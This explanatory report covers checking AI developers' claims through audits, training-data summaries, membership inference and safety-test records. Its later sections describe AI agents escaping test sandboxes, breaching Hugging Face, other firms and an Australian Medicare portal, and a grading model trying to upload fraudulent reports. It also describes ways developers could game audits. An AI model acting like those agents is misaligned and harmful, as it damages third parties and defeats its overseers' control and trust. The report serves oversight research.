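Asking a model more questions won't necessarily expose this kind of special treatment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports experiments on detecting answers that somebody had altered to look plausible. A detector with access to only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however much data and computing power it had. It improved as it got access to more of the model's internal activity.

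### Hiding the questions that count

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop a company from preparing special answers for the questions an auditor uses. They call it an oblivious audit, because the company never learns which questions those were. In Tarnfield's case it would work like this:

1. Tarnfield and the authority agree on a large pool of questions, say 30,000 harmful requests.
2. Tarnfield answers all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
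3. The authority picks 300 at random and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.
4. The authority calculates the refusal rate from the 300 answers.

Tarnfield can't doctor just the 300 answers that count. It would have to doctor enough of the 30,000 that a random sample would probably look good, and the more it changes, the more likely it is that the authority will notice. For that, the authority needs some check questions, to which it already knows the model's real answers. If a company changes a share s of its answers, and fails to recognise each of k check questions with probability q, the chance of discovery is

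1 − (1 − q × s)^k.

Godinot and colleagues tried the method on simple classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often they get a "yes". One classifier predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. To hide half of its racial gap, a company would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in an oblivious one. The oblivious audit raised the chance of discovery from 37% to 60% with 20 check questions, and from 68% to 90% with 50. The gain was tiny where one group was small and the gap slight. In a test on hate speech in different languages, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 check questions.

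Retrieval takes little computing time. Reading one entry took about 0.12 seconds from a one-gigabyte database and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte database. Tarnfield's larger expense would be producing answers that nobody reads. At 1,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, 30,000 answers would cost $300, which is trivial for a large developer.

However, the guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and it fits Tarnfield's refusal claim much better than its identity claim. Tarnfield would know that all 30,000 requests belonged to an audit, and could answer every one with the tested model while the public used another. Hiding the sample would not prevent this. The authority could detect it only by comparing the audit answers with answers obtained from the public service without Tarnfield's knowledge. Because a language model words its answers differently each time,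 a single mismatch would prove little, so the authority would need an equality test across many answers.

### Buying access anonymously, and testing again

Officials or a contractor can check what the public gets most simply by opening ordinary accounts, paying for them and sending ordinary prompts. The rank-based test suits this well because its prompts come from real conversations and it sends each one only once. Only an anonymous purchase keeps the developer from knowing who is asking. The Commission can have a developer switch off logging during an evaluation, but that hides only the questions.

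The authority can also use anonymous accounts to help with the missing reference, by comparing their answers with those from its official account. A test such as AgentProv needs only the two sets of answers, not the weights. If they match, that is decent evidence that the official account gets the same model as everyone else, and that the authority's own test results apply to the public service. The authority still won't know whether either account reaches the model that Tarnfield tested before release, unless someone recorded that model's answers at the time.

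Anthropic's routing error shows why the purchases should be spread across accounts and platforms. Once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's next messages too, so 200 requests from one account would have revealed much less than one request from each of 200 accounts. The error rate peaked at 16% overall but at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An authority that bought access only through Google would almost certainly have missed the error. If Tarnfield offers a less restricted version to vetted customers, anonymous buyers won't be able to reach it, so officials will have to demand access openly.

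The same episode is a strong argument for repeating the test. The error rate rose from about 0.8% to 20 times that at its worst, after a change that nobody would have reported to a regulator as an update. Testing only when a developer announces a new version would miss such changes. After a real update, the authority also needs new reference answers, and the earlier safety tests need repeating because their results describe the old model.

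Frequent testing is affordable. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip, though the auditor needs the model's weights. The main drawback is false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest company about 18 times a year. If officials acted only after a second test with fresh prompts also failed, this would fall to about once a year, as long as the errors were independent. They would not be independent if a persistent cause, such as a new system prompt, made both tests fail.

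A repeated mismatch shows that something differs, but not what or why. Wang and colleagues warn that a failed test does not prove substitution or misconduct. To tell a routing error from a lie, officials would have to see Tarnfield's deployment records and check which weights its servers had loaded, or require it to serve the model on attested hardware.

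## Can claims about training data be checked?

Tarnfield's second claim is that its training data excluded pirated books. An outsider can sometimes disprove such a claim by testing the finished model, but confirming it would require the company's records.

Claims about whether a developer used pirated books are hard to check by testing the model. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled on a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which Alsup considered fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that it had no right to keep those. A novel's text is the same in both kinds of copy, so a regulator who gets a model to recite the novel can't tell from that which kind the developer used.

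### What the EU summary discloses

EU law requires a public summary of training content, even for open-source models. The summary follows a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Part of the template | What the developer discloses | Would pirated books show up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | The model, its release date, the types of data, their size within broad ranges, the last collection date, the languages | No |
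| 2.1. Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a general description of the rest | By name, only if the collection is large |
| 2.2. Private datasets from others | Whether the company has licences; the names of other private datasets, if publicly known | Probably not |
| 2.3. Scraped data | The crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | If a pirate site is among those domains |
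| 2.4. User data | Whether the company trained on users' conversations or data from its other products | No |
| 2.5. Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | No |
| 2.6. Other sources | A description of anything else, such as books the company scanned | Only if the company describes them |
| 3. Data processing | How the company respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | No, only the method for removing them |

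A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the company used. Suppose Tarnfield took 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, including a free download of 200,000 pirated books averaging 130,000 tokens each. The books would total 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the public data. Tarnfield could therefore follow the template without naming the collection.

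The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out a "work-by-work assessment" and checks on whether a developer used specific content. The Office could therefore accept Tarnfield's summary without looking for pirated books. The Commission reasons that copyright holders should enforce their own rights in court, using the summaries as a starting point, but this only works if the summaries are informative.

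### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 metrics for grading these summaries. Each metric covers one piece of information, such as the name of a crawler, and an evaluator scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores are averaged, with more weight on important items, into one score for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency includes clarity and completeness, and usefulness covers how easily readers can find and understand the information.

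By 12 January 2026 they had found five summaries to assess.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Referred readers to research papers for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
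| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A missing field on synthetic data |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole sections missing, including details of user data |

Blankvoort and colleagues included Microsoft's file because its structure matched the template, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as an EU summary. Microsoft answered the question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The good scores came mostly from small, open projects, and from Bria, which trains only on licensed data and so has little to disclose.

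These scores measure the quality of a document. The evaluators didn't have the training data, so a developer could get an A for a false summary if it was complete and clear.

The large developers began to publish around the time enforcement started in August 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July. On 7 August the same research team counted 39 summaries and thought 20 models still lacked one (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The team's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and 46 models without one. All the companies below have published at least one summary. The last column gives a model that the researchers think legally requires a summary, though their analysis is preliminary.

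| Developer | Example of a published summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Example of a missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ | Nova 2 Sonic |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | None listed |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | None listed |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C | VITRA |
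| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | Devstral 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | None listed |

In early August the team could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The list now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but not Alibaba or Moonshot.

The list of domains is the most useful entry for a copyright holder, but on 7 August AI Accountability Lab reported that no company had named the sites it crawled. Most companies named Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, without giving the version, so an author can't look up which pages were in it. The lab also objects to phrases such as "may use" in descriptions of filters, because a reader can't tell whether the company used the filter.

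OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, has the same gaps. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services" instead of domain names. OpenAI writes that it uses a US government list of notorious pirate markets "as a signal" when it decides which sites to exclude. This statement is more cautious than Tarnfield's and probably more honest, since a filter that works by website can miss a pirated book uploaded elsewhere. But the statement gives an official very little to test.

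Checking a filing for consistency can still raise questions. OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. The early date may refer to older material that somebody else collected for it, or to the age of the pages. An author who wants to know whether OpenAI copied a website in 2014 needs to know which explanation is correct.

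### California's AB 2013 and the xAI case

Since 1 January 2026, California's training data law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed them. A developer must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain.

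Almost every large developer will answer that its data include copyrighted material, because most of the web is under copyright. The answer would be the same whether the developer collected its data lawfully or used a pirate library. OpenAI's California summary covers all its systems together and groups the data into a few broad sources, such as public material and partnerships. Tarnfield could write a similar page without mentioning pirated books.

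AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The most likely way to enforce it is through California's unfair competition law, under which the state could sue a developer that published no summary or an inadequate one.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California from enforcing its training data disclosure law against the company. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

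xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, and no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. Its brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give consumers accurate facts about a product.

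According to Popular AI, California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. If the state wins on the first argument, it will have a harder time demanding a list of books later.

### What the finished model can reveal

An author who gets nothing useful from a summary can test the model. Membership inference is a family of tests that ask whether a text is unusually familiar to a model, which would suggest that the developer trained on it. The usual measure is the model's loss on a text of n tokens,

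L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word that actually comes next. A low loss isn't enough by itself, because any model can predict a cliché. Better tests compare the loss with that of similar models that never saw the text. They need token probabilities, which is grey-box access.

The tests perform poorly on single texts. Researchers measure them by the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to a billion parameters and gave the tester large advantages, including many reference models trained for comparison. The result still stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and many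 verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin flip.

Testing a whole collection works much better than testing one passage, because weak signals add up. Suppose a test flags 10% of passages that a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. One flagged passage proves almost nothing. But among 1,000 independent passages from a publisher's catalogue, the test should flag about 50 if the model never saw them and about 100 if it did. Chance would rarely move the count of 50 by more than 14. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues used this approach to tell training data from held-out data across parts of the Pile, a public corpus, with no false positives.

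Testers need a fair comparison group, and many studies lack one. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the publishing company of one of the researchers. They asked each model to pick the real passage from a set that also contained paraphrases, and compared results for books published before and after the model's training. On paywalled text, GPT-4o's results gave an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, which suggests that OpenAI had trained on that text. But old and new books also differ in subject and vocabulary, which could affect the score. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that on several standard test sets, a simple program that did not use the model separated training text from other text better than the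 published tests did.

Ordinary membership inference has no known false-positive rate, but a publisher can create a test that has one by planting markers in advance. It writes 1,000 random sentences, hides one in its online books, and keeps the other 999 private. The test then checks whether a model assigns the published sentence a higher probability than any of the others. If the model wasn't trained on the books, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000.

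It is hard to get a model to memorize a marker. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times gave a detection score (AUC) of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a newer method, which creates several reworded versions of a text, each with its own hidden statistical pattern. One version is published and the rest are kept private, and the method compares how familiar the model is with each. It detected test collections that appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the training data. Markers can't show whether a model was trained on the millions of unmarked books already in pirate libraries.

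The most persuasive test is extraction, in which the tester gives the model the start of a passage and sees whether it continues word for word. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial products in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* and recovered 77% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96% of a book when they bypassed its safeguards.

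A model is very unlikely to produce a novel of that length by luck, so a result like this is close to proof that the text was in the training data. Failure to extract a book is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models don't memorise most books. In a lawsuit against Meta, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors showed that the company had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train Llama, yet nobody could get the model to produce more than 50 words from any of them. Safeguards can also make a model refuse to continue, whatever its training data, as when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4% of *Harry Potter*.

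A successful extraction is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarnfield trained on a particular novel, and that extraction succeeds for 5% of the books a model has trained on and almost never for others. A success would make the official nearly certain, while a failure would lower the estimate only to about 49%. Testing more books helps if Tarnfield used a whole pirate library, since extraction would probably succeed for at least one famous title. But famous books are also the ones that people quote and copy most online and that a company is most likely to have bought, so the text might not have come from a pirate library.

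So even if the model reproduces a complete *Harry Potter*, that doesn't refute Tarnfield's claim, which is about pirated copies. The tester would need the output to include something found only in the pirated file, such as its scanning errors or a pirate site's notice at the front. Otherwise, the tester would have to check the company's records to find out where the copy came from.

### Records, and how courts obtain them

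The best record for checking claims about training data is a data manifest, which lists every file with its source, date, licence and fingerprint. An inspector could pick a novel from the manifest and trace it to a receipt or a download. China's standard for generative AI already expects companies to record the date and source of data they collect themselves.

Crawler logs show which pages a company's software copied and when. Outsiders can partly check them against websites' own visitor logs. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, so a publisher can search its own logs for them. A match shows that OpenAI copied a page but not that it trained on it. Crawler logs may also miss the most important case, since the pirated books in the lawsuits came largely from downloads of whole libraries. An inspector would also have to look at storage records, file-sharing software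 and staff messages.

So far, courts have done more than regulators to expose records of training data. Writers who sued Anthropic learned through the case how many books it had downloaded and from which libraries. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over nearly 500,000 of those books. In another case, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' lawyers inspect training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. A similar arrangement could work for regulators.

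Even a court can doubt a company's account of its training data without knowing what the company used. Meta told magazine publishers' lawyers about only nine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. A federal judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Companies may also have deleted the data. OpenAI deleted two collections of books that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library, before authors sued it, and in November 2025 a court ordered it to hand over internal messages about why.

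In his ruling, Judge Alsup treated keeping a pirated library and training on its books as separate acts, and Anthropic hadn't trained on everything it downloaded. If inspectors found a pirated library on Tarnfield's servers, they would have good reason to doubt its claim. But Tarnfield could still reply that it had filtered those books out before training, and inspectors would need the final dataset to check that.

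### Searching the dataset

Suppose Tarnfield gives an inspector the whole dataset, and one document in 10,000 is unlawful. The inspector draws 4,000 documents at random, the minimum sample per type of data under China's standard. The chance that none of them is unlawful is

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.67.

If a million documents in a dataset of 10 billion were unlawful, the inspector's sample would contain none of them two times out of three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to sample about 30,000 documents.

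Whether the inspector samples documents or tokens matters even more for books. Suppose the dataset has 10 billion documents and 15 trillion tokens, and includes the 200,000 pirated books from the earlier example. Only one document in 50,000 is a pirated book, so a sample of 4,000 documents would miss them all about 92% of the time. But because books are long, these make up 0.17% of the tokens. If the inspector instead picks 4,000 tokens at random and reads the passage around each, about seven should fall in a pirated book, and the chance of missing them all drops to about 0.1%. The inspector still has to recognise the passages and trace them to a source, which again requires a manifest.

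An inspector with a copy of the dataset can search all of it instead of relying on samples. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index of 5 trillion tokens that can be searched for a phrase of any length in a fraction of a second. An authority could take a distinctive sentence from each book in a known pirate library and search for all of them. This would be far more thorough than any test of the model, and it could support a negative finding. If none of 200,000 sentences turned up, that library was almost certainly not in the dataset in readable form. The search wouldn't rule out pirate libraries that the authority didn't know about.

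### Was this the dataset that Tarnfield used?

A dishonest company could delete pirated books from a dataset before handing it over, so an inspector also needs to establish that training on the submitted dataset produced the model's weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which builds on earlier work on proving that a company had trained a model itself. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the data in the order the model saw them, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The inspector then:

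1. checks that the transcript matches commitments the developer made during training;
2. picks some segments of the training run, each of which lies between two checkpoints;
3. loads the first checkpoint of a segment, trains it on the listed data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If Tarnfield had trained on books that it later removed from the list, the recomputed weights would differ from the saved ones. The developer also has to fix in advance the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so that it can't choose a convenient order afterwards.

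Choi and colleagues added a check that takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining. A model fits data best just after training on it, so its loss on a listed batch should dip at the next checkpoint and then partly recover. If there is no dip, the model probably didn't train on that batch at that point. This check can expose a false entry in the list, but it is much less useful for finding books the list leaves out, which are what matter for Tarnfield's claim. To find those, the inspector has to re-run segments of the training.

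Suppose Tarnfield-2's training took about a million chip-days and left 1,000 segments. Re-running 20 of them would take about 20,000 chip-days, or three weeks on 1,000 chips. If Tarnfield had spread the pirated books evenly through training, every one of the 20 would contain some. If it had put them all in one segment, an inspector choosing 20 at random would have only a 2% chance of including it. The inspector could raise the odds by targeting segments where the model suddenly got better at predicting novels.

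The comparison also has to be precise, because rounding can make the same training run end in slightly different weights on different chips, which could hide the effect of a few books. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip by recording how the original run had rounded its numbers. Their largest language model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues also worked with small models. Researchers have found ways to forge some kinds of training record. A zero-knowledge proof of training could also link a model to its dataset without showing anyone the data, but somebody would still have to search the dataset for books.

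Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's template requires developers to keep checkpoints or a record of the order of their training data. Keeping these records is affordable. A checkpoint that allows training to resume takes roughly 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 400 billion parameters would fill 4.8 petabytes, a small amount for a company that runs tens of thousands of chips. But the developer has to arrange to keep these records before training starts, so a regulator that first asks for them after a complaint will probably be too late.

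If another model generated some of Tarnfield-2's training data, even a perfect transcript of Tarnfield-2's training might not show what that other model was trained on. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If Tarnfield-1 had been trained on pirated books and then generated part of Tarnfield-2's training data, Tarnfield could truthfully report that Tarnfield-2's dataset contained no pirated books. A regulator that wanted to know about this indirect use would have to ask for Tarnfield-1's training records too.

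## Can claims about safety testing be checked?

Tarnfield's third claim is that Tarnfield-2 scored below the danger threshold in a cyberattack test. In the earlier example, the model solved 52 of 200 tasks, or 26%, and the threshold was 40%. The score is reassuring only if six statements are true, and no single record confirms them all.

| Statement | What would confirm it | What could still be wrong |
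|---|---|---|
| Tarnfield ran the test | Time-stamped transcripts, and records of the chips it used | Very little, if the auditor gets the originals |
| It tested this model | A fingerprint of the weights that staff loaded for the test | Tarnfield may have changed the model since |
| It used the set-up it describes | The system prompt, tools, filter settings and network logs | Documents may describe the set-up that staff planned, not the one they got |
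| Its testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities | The number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and transcripts of failed attempts | A better team might get further |
| The score was 26% | The transcripts and the scoring program | The scoring program may misjudge answers |
| Tarnfield left out no higher score | A list of every test, computing records, and interviews with staff | Someone may have run a test that isn't on the list |

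Most of this evidence requires outside-the-box access, because a new test through an API wouldn't show what Tarnfield did in the original test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that developers have no standard procedure for disclosing internal records to outside investigators.

Published reports rarely give readers enough detail to check claims about safety testing. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information seldom includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

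### How the set-up changes the score

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and the safety threshold were 80%, OpenAI could truthfully file a score above or below it for the same model, depending on the set-up.

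The gap on a cyberattack test could be smaller or larger than this. A developer wants a high score on a reasoning test, so it looks for the set-up that produces one. But a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities saves it the cost of extra safeguards, so it has a reason to stop at the standard set-up.

OpenAI measured an even larger effect after its agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. It built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during that test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. A developer could truthfully report either rate, but the lower one better describes the product, while the higher one better describes the model that its own researchers use.

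The number of attempts matters too. Suppose Tarnfield-2 always solves 40 of the 200 tasks, has a 20% chance per attempt on another 60, and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each task, its expected score is

(40 + 60 × 0.2) ÷ 200 = 26%.

With ten attempts at each, it is

(40 + 60 × (1 − 0.8^10)) ÷ 200 ≈ 47%,

which is above the threshold. A real attacker can often try again, so the second score is probably the more relevant one.

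Time limits have a similar effect. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had mostly used an unusually large amount of reasoning. In the incidents Anthropic later analysed, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A developer that cut off every run after an hour would have a cheaper test and probably a lower score. OpenAI now says evaluations are most useful when they match the length of the tasks a model does in deployment.

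Some tasks may also be impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If the same share of Tarnfield's 200 tasks, or 44, had no solution, the model would have solved 52 of the remaining 156, or 33%. An auditor can find out whether the model lacked the ability or the test was broken by reading the failed attempts and having an expert try some of the tasks.

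### Errors in scoring and missing results

Even a complete set of transcripts must be scored, and developers increasingly use AI to do this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes how an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. An automated grader marked some responses in that task correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In October, another of the company's grading models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

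An auditor can deal with this by having people rescore a random sample. If the human scorers disagree with the program on 10 of 100 answers, the auditor knows that the 26% needs correcting and in which direction. Rescoring requires the transcripts, because a file of final scores would only let the auditor check the arithmetic.

Regulators will find it harder to establish that a company left nothing out. Suppose Tarnfield-2 has a 42% chance of succeeding at each task, just above the 40% threshold. A single run of 200 tasks would score below the threshold about a quarter of the time. If Tarnfield ran the test five times, there would be nearly an 80% chance that at least one run scored below it, and the company could report only that run without falsifying anything.

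OpenAI's disclosures show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a list of incidents is complete. Forlini reports that the company had described 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. The following month, California said in its complaint that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, since one incident can include several losses of control, and OpenAI may also have left out minor cases. An official would need the underlying list to find out why the counts differ.

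### What the companies knew in the summer of 2026

The incidents in these tests are a better case study than an invented company because the developers later published detailed accounts of what they had missed. The dates below come from those accounts, press reports and documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
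|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August or later | No date given | After 31 August |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September |
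| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage in an internal service, the company opened a security incident, made some fixes and resumed the tests. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems less than a week later.

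OpenAI's August account says its own monitoring produced an alert on 19 July and its investigators linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. This is hard to reconcile with California's complaint, which says OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it. The alert and the messages between the two companies would show what happened, but outsiders don't have them.

Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The evaluations came from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet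 access, and neither company knew that they did. The two organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing.

The same testing partner, Irregular, was involved in Google's incidents. In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies, one of which it mistook for the test's fictional target. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, the relevant developers had been told in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on the day The Wall Street Journal revealed them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

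News of the Medicare breach also took months to reach those affected. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance scheme and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing the agency responsible, at an address meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

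The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took a day and a half to see the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But the email came 83 days after the breach. Before it arrived, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber agency, published advice on 24 July about the Hugging Face attack, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

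### Would an earlier filing have revealed the weakness?

Published documents had already shown that models could get out of test environments. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped when researchers told it to try. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model had got around its restrictions to post test results on a public website, Fortune (2026) reported. These disclosures gave officials good reason to ask how securely the companies ran their tests.

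But the official would probably not have found the fault in Anthropic's tests from a filing. If the company had described its set-up to a regulator in June, it would have written, falsely but in good faith, that the models had no internet access. A consistency check would not have caught the error, because every document contained the same mistake. Anthropic's earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the behaviour behind the incidents, but the company says its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of anything this severe.

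OpenAI's case is different because some of its staff had seen the problem. Still, the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never meant to release, so SB 53 didn't require a transparency report on it. A confidential summary of risks from internal use might have covered it. But if the leaders of the July response hadn't understood what their colleagues saw in May, the people writing such a summary might not have either.

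OpenAI had tools that read models' reasoning and flagged suspicious behaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these cyberattack tests. A filing could have revealed this weakness if officials had asked which tests OpenAI monitored while they ran, and the company had answered honestly. None of the filings described earlier contains that question, although the EU's AI Office could put it in a request for information.

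Filing rules also depend on companies to follow them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a report the AI Act required after an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software service. Incident deadlines don't help much when a company is slow to find the problem. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, which took months in several of these cases.

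### What logs, a test register and interviews would have added

Network logs could have revealed Anthropic's faulty set-up fairly quickly. The test was supposed to have no internet access, so any connection to an outside address signalled a fault. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

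The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six. When the worst events are this rare, searching all the logs for a specific warning sign works much better than sampling.

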